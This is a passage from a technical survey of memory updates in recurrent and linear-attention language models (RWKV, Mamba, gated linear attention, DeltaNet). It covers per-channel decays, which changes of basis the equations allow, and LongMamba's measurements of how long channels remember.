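where ⊙ is the elementwise product and μ_k holds one learned number per residual channel. The values and receptances have their own blends, μ_v and μ_r. This is the token shift mentioned earlier. If μ_k is 1 for a residual channel, the key takes only the present token's value from that channel, and if it is 0, only the previous token's. The token shift thus acts on residual channels, before the matrix W_k, while the decay w acts on inner channels, after it.

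### RWKV-5 and RWKV-6: decays move to the keys

Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, replaced the two running numbers per channel with a table for each head. Eagle is RWKV-5 and Finch is RWKV-6. A head with P channels has a table S with P rows and P columns. Let m number the rows and c the columns. Eagle's update is

S_{t,m,c} = w_m S_{t−1,m,c} + k_{t,m} v_{t,c},

and the head reads the table with the receptance:

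y_{t,c} = Σ_m r_{t,m} (S_{t−1,m,c} + u_m k_{t,m} v_{t,c}).

Each row belongs to a key channel and each column to a value channel. The decay has the index m, so it belongs to the key channel. For an earlier token j, the weight on the value v_{j,c} is

Σ_m r_{t,m} w_m^(t−1−j) k_{j,m},

which is the same for every value channel c in the head. A value channel's past is spread over P cells with P different half-lives, and the receptance decides at each token which of them to read. Key channel m sets how strongly each token writes to row m, but the content of that row comes from all the value channels.

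This changes what a per-channel decay means. In RWKV-4, a channel with a half-life of 700 tokens holds its own values for that long, apart from the effect of the keys. In RWKV-5, the same decay applies to a row of the table, which corresponds to a state index in Mamba. To find the content that lasts 700 tokens, a researcher has to look across a whole row, which contains one cell from each value channel. Mamba-2 has almost the same table, but all rows in a head decay at the same rate.

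The table also makes the memory larger. With 64 channels, an RWKV-4 layer stores 128 running numbers, while a head of the same width stores a 64-by-64 table, which has 4,096.

RWKV-6 computes its decays from the text. For each token the layer finds

w_t = exp(−exp(d_t)), with d_t = λ + tanh(x_t A) B,

where x_t is a token-shifted vector, λ is a learned vector, and A and B are learned matrices. In the two Finch models from the paper, with 1.6 and 3.1 billion parameters, A and B pass the signal through only 64 numbers. The layer also computes the token-shift blends from the text, through 32 numbers. Peng, Goldstein and colleagues write that each channel of w_t can now vary independently over time. That is slightly too strong, because in these models a layer's decays at a token all follow from the same 64 numbers and fixed offsets. As with Mamba's step sizes, groups of decays may rise and fall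 together.

### Gated linear attention and its choice of gate

Linear attention is attention without the softmax, which lets the layer replace the growing list of past tokens with a fixed table. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, start from the most general table with decay:

S_t = G_t ⊙ S_{t−1} + k_tᵀ v_t,

where k_t and v_t are row vectors and G_t is a second table, of the same size as S, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. Each cell could then have a decay of its own at every token. Computing such a table from the text with one full matrix would take far too many parameters, so the various designs differ in how they simplify G_t.

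Mamba-1 still gives each cell its own decay, while Mamba-2 uses a single number for the whole table of a head. Gated linear attention takes a middle course and uses one decay for each row:

S_{t,m,c} = α_{t,m} S_{t−1,m,c} + k_{t,m} v_{t,c}, y_{t,c} = Σ_m q_{t,m} S_{t,m,c}.

The decay α_{t,m} belongs to the key index m, as in RWKV-6, and all the value channels of the head share it. Yang and colleagues also tried giving the columns their own factors, making each cell's decay the product of a row factor and a column factor, but this brought only marginal improvements in preliminary experiments. That is weak but direct evidence that, once the rows can decay at different rates, separate decay rates for the value channels add little to performance.

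The layer computes its decays as

α_t = σ(x_t W₁W₂ + b)^(1/τ), with τ = 16,

where σ squeezes each number into the range between 0 and 1, and W₁ reduces the input to 16 numbers. The exponent makes the memory fade more slowly. If σ returns 0.5, the decay is 0.5^(1/16), about 0.958, and the half-life is 16 tokens rather than one. The standard layer has half as many key channels as residual channels and as many value channels as residual channels. With 1,000 residual channels and ten heads, each head has a table of 50 rows and 100 columns, and the layer uses 500 decays per token for 1,000 value channels.

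Yang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. On the WikiText benchmark, gated linear attention reached a perplexity of 17.22, Mamba 17.06, and RetNet, whose decay doesn't depend on the text, 18.64. On FDA, which tests extracting information from documents, gated linear attention scored 19.9 percent, RetNet 14.3 percent, Mamba 6.2 percent and a transformer 27.4 percent. Yang and colleagues think gated linear attention beat Mamba on FDA because it has a larger memory, and beat RetNet because its decays respond to the text. On a harder form of associative recall, in which the model must answer several queries, models whose memory is a matrix beat both Hyena and RWKV-4.

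### The delta rule and why it mixes rows

A decay shrinks a whole row at once, so it cannot remove the value stored under one key while keeping a value stored under another if both keys use that row. DeltaNet, an earlier form of linear attention, deals with this by first reading what the table already holds under the current key and then correcting it. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, give the update, which, with rows for keys and columns for values, becomes

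S_{t,m,c} = S_{t−1,m,c} + β k_{t,m} (v_{t,c} − Σ_n k_{t,n} S_{t−1,n,c}).

The sum over n is the value that the table currently returns for the key k_t, and the difference in the brackets is the error. The layer computes β, a number between 0 and 1, from the text at each token, and β sets how much of the error the layer corrects. The update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the retrieved value and the desired value v_t. If the key has length 1 and β is 1, the table returns exactly v_t for this key after the update.

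Channels mix in this sum because the new content of row m depends on the old content of every row n. Suppose one column of a two-row table holds the numbers 1 and 0, the key is (0.6, 0.8), and β is 1. The table currently returns 0.6 for this key, and the layer writes the value 0 under the key to erase it. After the update the column holds 0.64 and −0.48. Row 2 was empty and now holds content from row 1, which a decay could not produce.

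This exchange makes the erasure precise. Reading the new column with the key (0.6, 0.8) gives 0, but reading it with the perpendicular key (0.8, −0.6) gives 0.8, the same as before the update. A decay that set row 1 to zero would have made both readings 0.

The delta rule keeps the columns separate. The update for value channel c contains no other value channel, and all the value channels in the head still share the same weights over past tokens. But the rule mixes the rows, which is where RWKV-5, RWKV-6 and gated linear attention apply their decays, so a row no longer has its own half-life. In plain DeltaNet, content fades only when a later key points in a similar direction, however many tokens have passed.

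With one decay per row, the total decay between two tokens is a product of ordinary numbers, which a layer can compute for many tokens at once. The delta rule instead needs a product of matrices. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) describes an algorithm that avoids processing the tokens one by one during training, which made it possible to train DeltaNet on language at moderate scale. Keeping memory cells independent was partly a convenience for training, and designers could stop doing so once they had a faster method.

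DeltaNet has no way to clear its memory quickly. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a decay back and reported that the combination, Gated DeltaNet, beat both Mamba-2 and DeltaNet on language modelling, recall and long texts. With column vectors k_t and v_t, the update is

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and α_t and β_t are single numbers for a head. The layer computes both from the text. Hybrid language models in the Qwen3.5 family use this update.

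How much the rows exchange in a trained model depends on the keys it processes. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) predicted how a small write to the memory of Qwen3.5-0.8B would change the model's later output, using a formula that includes the decays but omits the exchange between rows. For eight learned write patterns, the median fit was R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Young explains that the omitted term is small when a write is nearly perpendicular to the keys that follow it. For those writes, the memory behaved almost as if it only decayed. But eight patterns in a small model are little evidence about the rest of the table, and the fit would be worse for content that later keys overwrite.

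### RWKV-7: separate rates for rows that mix

RWKV-7 combines the decays of RWKV-6 with a more flexible delta rule. Peng and colleagues write the table with its rows and columns swapped. In the layout used above, the update is

S_{t,m,c} = w_{t,m} S_{t−1,m,c} − a_{t,m} κ_{t,m} Σ_n κ_{t,n} S_{t−1,n,c} + k̃_{t,m} v_{t,c}.

The first term decays each row at its own rate. The second reads the table with a unit-length removal key κ and subtracts part of the result. The third writes the new value with a replacement key k̃. Both keys start from the same projection of the token-shifted input but differ because of learned constants for each key channel. Young therefore describes RWKV-7's write as two outer products, whereas DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet use one.

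The layer computes the numbers a_{t,m}, between 0 and 1, from the text, and they set how much is erased from each row. They also allow copying, which the original delta rule does not. For example, suppose a table has two rows, κ is (0.71, −0.71), a is close to 1 for row 1 and close to 0 for row 2, and the decays are about 0.545 and 1 respectively. Row 1 then receives half of row 2's content and keeps less than 5 percent of its own, while row 2 stays as it was.

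Peng, Zhang and colleagues want this for state tracking, which means following a situation as it changes, such as which cup hides a ball after several swaps. They cite a result that recurrent models whose memory cells only decay separately cannot represent some functions of this kind. They prove that RWKV-7 can recognize every regular language (a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize) with a constant number of layers. The proof shows that such solutions exist, but training may not find them. The released models also use only part of the range in which an update can flip the sign of stored content, because training had been unstable.

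RWKV-7 computes its decay as w_t = exp(−e^(−0.5) · sigmoid(d_t)), so w always lies between about 0.545 and 1. A single token can never clear a row through decay alone, although five consecutive tokens with w near its minimum would leave about 5 percent of the row's content. Faster erasure has to come from the removal term. A half-life computed from w would therefore describe only one of the two ways a row loses content, and would miss whatever arrives from other rows.

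The 2.9-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model averaged 71.5 percent on a set of English benchmarks, against 62.9 percent for an RWKV-6 model of about the same size. RWKV-7 was also trained on 5.6 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as RWKV-6, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much the new memory contributes. In a separate test, newly trained two-layer models with a table memory of 8,192 numbers recalled 72.9 percent of 256 stored pairs.

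RWKV-7 returns to fixed blends for its token shift, mainly to speed up training, but its decays, removal rates and gates still depend on the text.

### The designs side by side

In the table below, a content channel is an inner channel whose values the layer stores and later returns. In designs with keys, the content channels are the value channels. A cell is one number in the memory. Yang et al. and Peng, Zhang et al. each wrote many of these updates in a single notation, which makes them easier to compare.

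| Design | Separate for each content channel | Shared across a head or layer | Depends on the input | Do cells exchange content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyena | Long filters, short filter, multipliers | Hidden layers of the filter network | Multipliers | No |
| MultiHyena | Stored values | One long filter per head, match with the query | Match with the query | No |
| RWKV-4 | Decay, key, weight of the current token, output gate | Nothing inside the memory step | Key, output gate | No |
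| Mamba-1 | Step size, row of A, and so a decay for each cell | B and C, for the whole layer | Step size, B, C | No |
| Mamba-2 | Stored values, output gate | One decay per head, B and C | Step size, B, C, output gate | No |
| Mamba-3 | Stored values; in the four-input version, constants for writing and reading | One decay per head, rotation, B and C | Step size, A, B, C, rotation | In pairs, within one channel |
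| RWKV-5 | Stored values, output gate | One decay per key channel | Key, receptance, output gate | No |
| RWKV-6 | Stored values, output gate | One decay per key channel | Decays, key, receptance, token shift, output gate | No |
| Gated linear attention | Stored values, output gate | One decay per key channel | Decays, key, query, output gate | No |
| DeltaNet | Stored values | Key, query, correction strength | Correction strength, key, query | Across rows, within one channel |
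| Gated DeltaNet | Stored values | One decay and one correction strength per head | Decay, correction strength, key, query | Across rows, within one channel |
| RWKV-7 | Stored values, output gate | One decay and one removal rate per key channel | Decays, removal rates, keys, receptance, output gate | Across rows, within one channel |

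## Which changes of basis the equations allow

The residual stream of a transformer passes the rotation test because its layers read and write through matrices that can undo a rotation. The scan in Mamba and the decaying average in RWKV-4 have no such matrix inside them, so a rotation of the inner channels has to be compatible with the memory update itself. Where no paper is named, the steps below are derived here from the layer equations in the two preceding sections.

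### The commutation argument

Start with one memory cell for each inner channel and decays that stay fixed. Put the decays on the diagonal of a matrix D, with zeros everywhere else. One step for the whole vector is then

h_t = D h_(t−1) + x_t.

Now describe the same memory in new coordinates, h′ = Rh and x′ = Rx, where R is any invertible matrix, such as a rotation. Multiplying the update by R gives

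h′_t = (R D R⁻¹) h′_(t−1) + x′_t.

The new coordinates hold the same information, but the new channels are separate only if R D R⁻¹ is diagonal too. Call that diagonal matrix D′. Then RD = D′R, and comparing the entries in row i and column j gives

R_ij (d_j − d′_i) = 0.

So R_ij can be nonzero only if old channel j and new channel i have the same decay. If all the old decays differ, each row of R can have only one nonzero entry, and because R is invertible, these entries lie in different columns. Such a matrix renumbers the channels and multiplies each by a constant, and is called a monomial matrix (*Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks*, 2024).

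If each decay must also stay in its channel, then D′ = D, so R must commute with D (RD = DR). This rules out renumbering the channels and leaves only scaling each one by a constant. If R is a rotation, which preserves lengths, each constant must be 1 or −1.

Mamba recomputes its decays at every token, which makes the condition stricter. The same R has to work at every token, so two channels cannot mix if their decays differ at even one token. The argument extends to mixers without decays. A channel-independent mixer gives token j the weight k_{t,j,c} in the output of channel c at token t, and R can blend two channels only if their weights agree for every pair of tokens. This requires identical filters in Hyena, while in Mamba-1 it requires equal step sizes at every token and equal rows of A.

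### Two channels turned by 45 degrees

Suppose one channel has a decay of 0.9 and another has a decay of 0.5, so their half-lives are about 6.6 tokens and one token. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the decay matrix as follows:

[[0.9, 0], [0, 0.5]] → [[0.7, 0.2], [0.2, 0.7]].

The diagonal entries are now the average of the two decays, and the off-diagonal entries are half their difference. At each token, each new channel keeps 0.7 of its own content and receives 0.2 of the other's. If the first new channel starts at 1 and the second at 0, they hold 0.7 and 0.2 after one token and 0.53 and 0.28 after two. After ten tokens they hold about 0.175 and 0.174, so what remains of the first channel's content is spread almost evenly over both.

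Neither new channel has a fixed half-life. The first channel loses 30 percent of its content in the first step but only about 10 percent per step later, when almost all that remains is the slow component.

The rotated memory still produces the same outputs if the layer rotates its inputs and then undoes the rotation on its outputs. But the layer no longer has separate channels, because it needs a full matrix where the original had two numbers. A rotated transformer still has the same design once the neighbouring matrices compensate.

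The rotated matrix still determines the original axes. At each step, a state along the direction (1, 1) shrinks by a factor of 0.9, and one along (1, −1) shrinks by a factor of 0.5. A state in any other direction changes direction as it shrinks. The axes are therefore a property of how the state decays, not just of how the software stores it.

### Equal and nearly equal decays

If three channels have decays of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the condition allows any invertible mixture of the first two. Tied decays therefore allow more changes of basis than distinct decays do.

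Mamba-2 uses one decay, a_t, for a whole head. The head's update is H_t = a_t H_{t−1} + B_t x_tᵀ, and its output is y_t = H_tᵀ C_t. If we replace x with Mx and H with HMᵀ, where M is any invertible matrix that mixes the head's channels, the update keeps its form and the output becomes My. The scan therefore has no preferred axes within a head.

A rotation in n dimensions has n(n−1)/2 free angles, or 2,096,128 for a layer with 2,048 inner channels. If those channels are split into 32 heads of 64 and each head is rotated separately, there are 64,512 free angles, about 3 percent as many. A Mamba-1 scan with distinct decays allows no rotation. By this algebra, the Mamba-2 scan allows rotations within a head but not rotations that mix heads with different decays. *LightMamba* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) states that the scan cannot be rotated, which is true only of rotations that mix such heads.

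Decays that are close but not equal fall between these cases. Take two channels with decays a and b, turn them by 45 degrees, and put content into one of the new channels. After n tokens, the amount that has leaked into the other, relative to the amount that remains, is

(aⁿ − bⁿ) / (aⁿ + bⁿ).

If two channels have decays of 0.99 and 0.98 per token, the difference between their weights is 5 percent of the sum after ten tokens and 47 percent after a hundred. Whether two channels are distinct in practice therefore depends on how many tokens back the model uses them.

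Some channels in Mamba-1 can start with nearly equal step sizes. Gu and Dao drew the initial step sizes at random between 0.001 and 0.1, so in a layer with 2,000 inner channels, neighbouring step sizes are about 0.00005 apart on average. For memory cells with A = −1, the leak between two channels with neighbouring step sizes is about 5 percent after 2,048 tokens, the length of Gu and Dao's training sequences. Between channels at opposite ends of the range, it is 46 percent after ten tokens.

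At the start of training, the scan separates slow channels from fast ones much more strongly than it separates a channel from its nearest neighbour. This estimate leaves out selection, which makes each channel respond differently to the text and can separate neighbours further. Training also changes the step sizes.

### What SiLU and the gate already do

Other steps in a Mamba block besides the scan work on one channel at a time, so the scan's effect on the axes has to be separated from theirs.

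Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, looked for every invertible matrix A that has a partner B with σ(Av) = Bσ(v) for all vectors v, where σ is an elementwise nonlinearity. Changing basis by A before the nonlinearity is then equivalent to changing basis by B after it. They proved that A must be a monomial matrix if σ is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable at all but finitely many points. For ReLU, the nonzero entries of A must be positive, and for the sigmoid function they must all equal 1.

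Their list of worked cases does not include SiLU, but SiLU meets the conditions of the theorem. To find which constants it allows, suppose SiLU(λv) = β·SiLU(v) for every v. Writing out both sides gives

λ(1 + e^(−v)) = β(1 + e^(−λv)).

Letting v go to 0 gives β = λ, and the equation then holds for every v only if λ = 1. SiLU therefore allows only renumbering the channels. Even a change of sign fails, because SiLU maps 2 to 1.76 but −2 to −0.24.

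Extra channels do not remove this kind of constraint. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that, for ReLU-like functions, all networks related by such symmetries, however wide, must have at least one hidden neuron dedicated to each essential class of parameters.

The elementwise gate singles out axes without any nonlinearity. Suppose the gate multiplies a vector u by a vector g, channel by channel. If we turn both by 45 degrees first, one channel of the product becomes

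(u₁ − u₂)(g₁ − g₂)/2 = (u₁g₁ − u₁g₂ − u₂g₁ + u₂g₂)/2.

Changing the basis of u and g can introduce cross terms such as u₁g₂, which the original gate never produces and no matrix applied afterwards can remove for every input. These terms vanish only if monomial matrices that renumber the channels in the same way act on both vectors. A gate therefore imposes the same restriction as a scan with distinct decays, and so does Mamba's short convolution, which has a separate filter for each channel.

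The scan therefore rules out no further rotations of the vector that enters the SiLU in Mamba-1. A Mamba-1 layer in which all channels had identical decays would still have special inner axes, as does the hidden layer of a transformer's feedforward block because of its own nonlinearity. The SiLU and the gate act within a single token, while the scan gives each axis a set of memory lengths that determine how long that channel's content lasts.

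If a researcher rotates the inner channels of a trained Mamba model before the SiLU and the output gets worse, the rotation need not have disrupted the model's memory. A cleaner test would rotate the vector just before the scan, undo the rotation just after it, and compute Δ, B and C from the unrotated vector. In Mamba-2, rotations within a head should then change nothing beyond rounding error, while rotations that mix heads with different decays should change the output.

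The other designs single out their inner axes in different ways:

- Hyena has no SiLU in its mixing step, but its elementwise products act like gates. They still allow rescaling, because doubling one factor and halving another leaves the product unchanged.
- RWKV-4 has a decay for each channel, and it also exponentiates the key of each channel separately. Its inner axes would be special even if all the decays were equal.
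- In RWKV-5, RWKV-6 and gated linear attention, the commutation argument applies to the key channels, because these have the decays. The memory update treats the value channels of a head alike, so only the output gate singles them out.
- DeltaNet's memory has no special key axes at all. Rotating the keys by R turns the erasing matrix I − βkkᵀ into R(I − βkkᵀ)Rᵀ, which is the same matrix built from the rotated key. RWKV-7 brings special axes back by giving each key channel its own decay and removal rate.

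DeltaNet's update is symmetric under any rotation of the keys, even though its memory cells exchange content. RWKV-4 lacks this symmetry, although its cells do not exchange content.

### Which designs single out residual channels

None of this fixes the axes of Mamba's residual stream. As in a transformer, the matrices that write to the stream and read from it can absorb a rotation, so the inputs to the convolution, the SiLU, the scan and the gate don't change. In Mamba-2, the matrices that compute the step sizes, B and C from the residual vector can absorb it too.

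Normalization is the only obstacle to rotating the basis. Mamba-2 uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each channel by a learned gain. Rotation doesn't change the size, but it does not commute with unequal gains. Wei and colleagues removed this problem in a trained Mamba-2 by moving the gains into the input projection. This leaves the output unchanged because scaling the channels before the projection is the same as scaling the columns of its matrix.

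LayerNorm, another common normalization, also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate. This removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), so the subtraction singles out that one direction rather than every axis. With 1,000 residual channels, the rotations that preserve this direction have 498,501 free angles, compared with 499,500 for all rotations.

Hyena and gated linear attention also read from the residual stream and write to it through matrices, so the same reasoning applies to them.

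RWKV is different, because its token shift works on the residual channels before any matrix does. RWKV-4 computes its keys as

k_t = W_k (M x_t + (I − M) x_{t−1}),

where M is a diagonal matrix that holds the blend μ_k. If we rotate the stream by R, the layer keeps this form only if it can use some new matrix W′ and a new diagonal M′. Matching the terms for the two tokens gives W′ = W_k R⁻¹ and, if W_k is invertible, M′ = R M R⁻¹. This is the condition from the commutation argument, with blends in place of decays. Two residual channels with blends of 0.9 and 0.5, turned by 45 degrees, would need the matrix [[0.7, 0.2], [0.2, 0.7]], which a token shift cannot represent.

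The same R must also work for the whole model, because layers joined by residual connections must all undergo the same change of basis, as Godfrey and colleagues point out. Each RWKV-4 block has five blends, three in time mixing and two in channel mixing, so R can mix two residual channels only if every blend in every block gives both channels the same weight.

The blends differ across channels from the start of training, because Peng and colleagues initialize them by channel number. In the first block, the key takes a fraction i/s of residual channel i from the current token and the rest from the previous token, where s is the number of residual channels. In a model with 768 channels, the current token's share is about 10 percent for channel 77 and 91 percent for channel 700. In later blocks, the initial blends are closer to 1 but still increase with channel number. Peng and colleagues also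 vary the constant that weights the current token in a repeating pattern of three values, which they say is meant to help the model treat different dimensions differently.

RWKV-4 also acts on residual channels individually when it writes to the stream. In the channel-mixing block, the sigmoid gate multiplies the output channel by channel after the last matrix, just before the layer adds it to the stream. The gate in the time-mixing block comes before the output projection, so it acts on inner channels.

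*Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports that the residual bases of separately trained transformers differ by an essentially random rotation. The algebra implies that two RWKV-4 models trained from different random starts should not differ in this way. Corresponding residual channels might even have the same numbers in both models, since every run starts with the same blends in the same order. Fitting a rotation between two such models would test this.

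The table applies the derivations above to each design. "Memory step" means the scan, filter or decaying update alone.

| Design | Steps that treat residual channels separately | Inner axes singled out by the memory step | Inner axes singled out by elementwise steps around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyena | Normalization only | Every channel | Every channel (products) |
| Mamba-1 | Normalization only | Every channel | Every channel (SiLU, gate) |
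| Mamba-2 | Normalization only | Heads, but not the channels within them | Every channel (gate) |
| RWKV-4 | Normalization, token shift, channel-mixing gate | Every channel | Every channel (output gate) |
| RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 | Normalization, token shift, channel-mixing gate | Key channels | Value channels (output gate) |
| RWKV-7 | Normalization, token shift | Key channels | Value channels (output gate) |
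| Gated linear attention | Normalization only | Key channels | Value channels (output gate) |

### What algebra cannot show

Training can single out axes that the algebra does not distinguish. Elhage and colleagues trained two more transformers with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One used the same rotation for every layer, and the other used a different rotation for each read and write. Both learned as well as an ordinary model, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3, so no residual axes stood out. With the shared rotation, however, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates where the layers computed. With separate rotations, only small tails remained.

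This points to Adam, the optimizer they used, which scales each weight's update separately and so depends on the basis the weights are stored in. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up on a 12-million-parameter model, also attributes the privileged basis to Adam. Peng and colleagues trained RWKV with Adam too, so its residual axes could stand out because of the optimizer as well as the token shift.

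Training can also restrict the choice of basis more than the equations do. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights, so it favours some rescalings of a channel over others even when the network's outputs are identical. Godfrey and colleagues note that their analysis ignores weight decay.

Special axes do seem more likely to be meaningful in some networks. Godfrey and colleagues counted the units in image classifiers that matched a human-labelled concept, then rotated the activations and counted again. In a standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the output of each residual block, the number of interpretable units fell as the rotation grew. It did not fall in a version without that ReLU, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which also lacks a ReLU there. The networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so a nonlinearity may encourage alignment with the axes.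 But the experiment didn't include layers with separate memories, and it counted matches with a fixed list of visual concepts, so a unit that matched one concept could also have responded to others.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) similarly reports that single neurons in transformer language models predict features of the text better than random combinations of neurons do. It also argues that features outnumber neurons, since GPT-3 probably knows of more people than it has neurons (roughly five million). Both claims can be true if each feature uses a few neurons and each neuron helps represent several features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) calls a representation partially basis-aligned when each feature direction has only a few nonzero coordinates, and fully basis-aligned when each has only one.

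A channel's decay rate constrains its meaning less directly. If a model has to remember for 500 tokens that a text is in French, and no later layer rewrites that information, some of the feature's weight must be on channels that decay slowly. But the commutation argument does not restrict the input projection, which can write "French" to one slow channel or spread it over two hundred.

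## How long each channel remembers, as measured

Mamba language models trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens do poorly on texts several times longer. *LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cause by measuring how far back individual inner channels reach.

### Maps of single channels

They gave Mamba-130M a text from the Pile, the dataset Gu and Dao had trained it on. For a sample of channels, they used Ali and colleagues' hidden attention formula to compute the weight of every earlier token on every later one. They counted a token as part of a channel's receptive field if its weight was above 10⁻³.

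Ye and colleagues plotted five channels from layer 12 on a text of 2,000 tokens. Three had short receptive fields, meaning that each output depended only on recent tokens. They call these local channels and compare them to convolutions or sliding-window attention. In the other two, which they call global channels, almost any earlier token could still affect the output at the end of the text. Another 48 channels, chosen at random from the model, showed both patterns. The paper describes most channels as local but doesn't report the fraction, and five channels are too few to estimate it.

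A receptive field in this sense is much longer than a half-life. If a channel has a constant decay and gives the latest token a weight of 0.1, that weight takes about 6.6 half-lives to fall a hundredfold to 10⁻³. A channel with a half-life of 69 tokens therefore has a receptive field of about 460 tokens, and a receptive field of 2,000 tokens requires a half-life of about 300. The length also depends on how strongly the channel writes and reads. If the latest token has a weight of 1, the receptive field is about ten half-lives long, so two channels with the same half-life can have receptive fields of different lengths.

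These maps show only what a channel could carry forward. Each weight multiplies the channel's input at the earlier token, so the channel carries little from that token if the input is close to zero. Later layers may also not use the channel's output.

### Why long memories fail on longer texts

Ye and colleagues then gave the same five channels a text of 16,000 tokens. The two global channels no longer covered the whole text, because memory decays exponentially with the sum of the step sizes. For example, if a memory cell has A = −1 and a step size of 0.0005 at every token, the step sizes add up to 1 after 2,000 tokens, and the cell keeps e⁻¹, or 37 percent, of its initial content. After 16,000 tokens they add up to 8, and it keeps e⁻⁸, or 0.03 percent.

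The other cells in the channel lose their content sooner. If the channel's A still has its starting values, −1 to −16, the second cell keeps 14 percent of its content after 2,000 tokens, and the average over all 16 cells is 3.6 percent.

The equations do not make this failure inevitable. Humphries and Midgley point out that Mamba's step sizes come from the softplus function, which has no positive lower bound, so they can be as small as the task requires. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on 256-token sequences to recall which symbol had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and it still solved the task perfectly on sequences of about a million tokens. A cell with A = −1 could keep 35 percent of its content over that distance if its step sizes averaged one millionth, which the softplus returns for an input of about −13.8. But this artificial task has only 16 symbols, and the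 language models that Ye and colleagues tested had not learned to preserve their memory in this way on long documents.

### Skipping tokens in the global channels

*LongMamba* reduces the memory loss without retraining the model. It first computes each channel's cumulative decay, which is the product of all the decays over a text of the training length, averaged over the channel's memory cells. Channels whose cumulative decay exceeds a threshold θ count as global. In these channels only, the method skips every token whose step size is below a second threshold, g. Skipping a token sets the decay to 1 and the write to 0, so the memory doesn't change.

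Suppose one token in 16 has a step size of 0.001 in some channel, and the other tokens have about 0.00047. The step sizes add up to 1 over 2,000 tokens, as in the example above, and to 8 over 16,000 tokens. If the method skips the tokens with the smaller step size in the longer text, the step sizes of the remaining 1,000 add up to 1 again, and the channel keeps 37 percent of its earliest content. But it loses whatever the 15,000 skipped tokens would have written, which Ye and colleagues expect to be less important.

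The threshold g has to rise with the length of the text. Ye and colleagues ran five sequences from the Pile through the model to find the distribution of step sizes in each channel. They used these distributions to calculate a threshold for each length, in steps of 1,000 tokens, choosing g to bring the expected cumulative decay back to its value at the training length. The calculation assumes that longer texts have the same distribution of step sizes as the five sequences.

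The filter improved results on long texts. On PG-19, a collection of books, the perplexity of the unmodified models rose above 40 beyond 10,000 tokens, while with the filter it stayed below 20 up to 60,000 tokens. On RULER, a set of synthetic tests of long-text skills, the filter raised the average score of Zamba2-1.2B, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers, from 7.0 to 31.6 percent at 16,000 tokens and from 2.7 to 13.8 percent at 32,000 tokens. These averages leave out two tasks on which both versions scored about zero. On a RULER task that hides a passkey in 32,000 tokens of essays, accuracy rose from 0 to 73 percent.

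The third test, LongBench-E, contains 13 tasks closer to real use. The filter roughly doubled the average score of two of the three models, although a few individual scores fell. Falcon-Mamba-7B, which Ye and colleagues tested on 21 tasks, improved less, from 23.4 to 26.2 percent.

DeciMamba, an earlier method for the same problem, drops tokens from all channels at once in the deeper layers. It raised Mamba-1.4B's average score on LongBench-E from 8.4 to 13.4 percent, while the new filter raised it to 17.3 percent. Ye and colleagues suggest that their method did better because it treats local and global channels differently. The two methods also choose tokens and layers differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the channels. Applying the filter to all channels, or to a random group of the same size, would have tested this more directly, but the paper's ablations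 vary only θ and the calibration texts.

### Where the line between local and global falls

The threshold θ determines which channels count as "global". Ye and colleagues tried eleven values, from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 0.5, and for each model chose the one with the best average score on LongBench-E. Each threshold can be converted into a half-life of L · ln 2 / (−ln θ) tokens, assuming a constant decay that reaches θ after L tokens.

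| Model | Training length (tokens) | Chosen θ | Half-life at the threshold (tokens) | LongBench-E average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,000 | 10⁻³⁰ | 20 | 8.4 → 17.3 percent |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 2,000 | 0.05 | 463 | 8.2 → 17.3 percent |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 4,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 241 | 11.4 → 17.8 percent |

In Mamba-1.4B, a channel with a half-life of just over 20 tokens counts as global, although it would retain practically nothing after 2,000 tokens. The classification step therefore selects the channels where filtering helps on this benchmark, rather than those that span the training text in the maps. In Mamba-1.4B, the selected channels may include many that decay quickly. The scores in the last column are also slightly optimistic, because the threshold was chosen on the same benchmark.

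Cumulative decay can also classify a channel with a long memory as local. Suppose a channel has a step size of 0.0001 at every token except one, where a step size of 10 clears the memory. With A = −1, its cumulative decay over 2,000 tokens is about 0.00004, far below 0.05. Yet before and after that token, the channel can retain content for many hundreds of tokens.

An ablation on Mamba2-1.3B gives some evidence on whether local and global channels form two separate classes. In Mamba-2 all the channels in a head share one decay, so the threshold in effect sorts heads. Ye and colleagues tried 16 thresholds between 0.075 and 0.00001, corresponding to half-lives from 535 down to 120 tokens. The average score peaked at 17.3 percent at a threshold of 0.05 and fell gradually to 14.9 percent at the lowest threshold. For comparison, repeating the calibration with ten different sets of texts gave a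 standard deviation of 0.4 points.

The 16 thresholds gave 16 different sets of task scores, so if the evaluation is repeatable, at least one head must lie between every two neighbouring thresholds. If the heads fell into two groups with a wide gap between them, every threshold in the gap would select the same heads and give the same scores. Over this range the heads therefore seem to form a continuum, and the local and global channels of the maps are best understood as its two ends. This is an inference from benchmark scores in Mamba-2, and a histogram of the half-lives of all channels in a trained Mamba-1 model would be better evidence.

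### Starting values in Mamba

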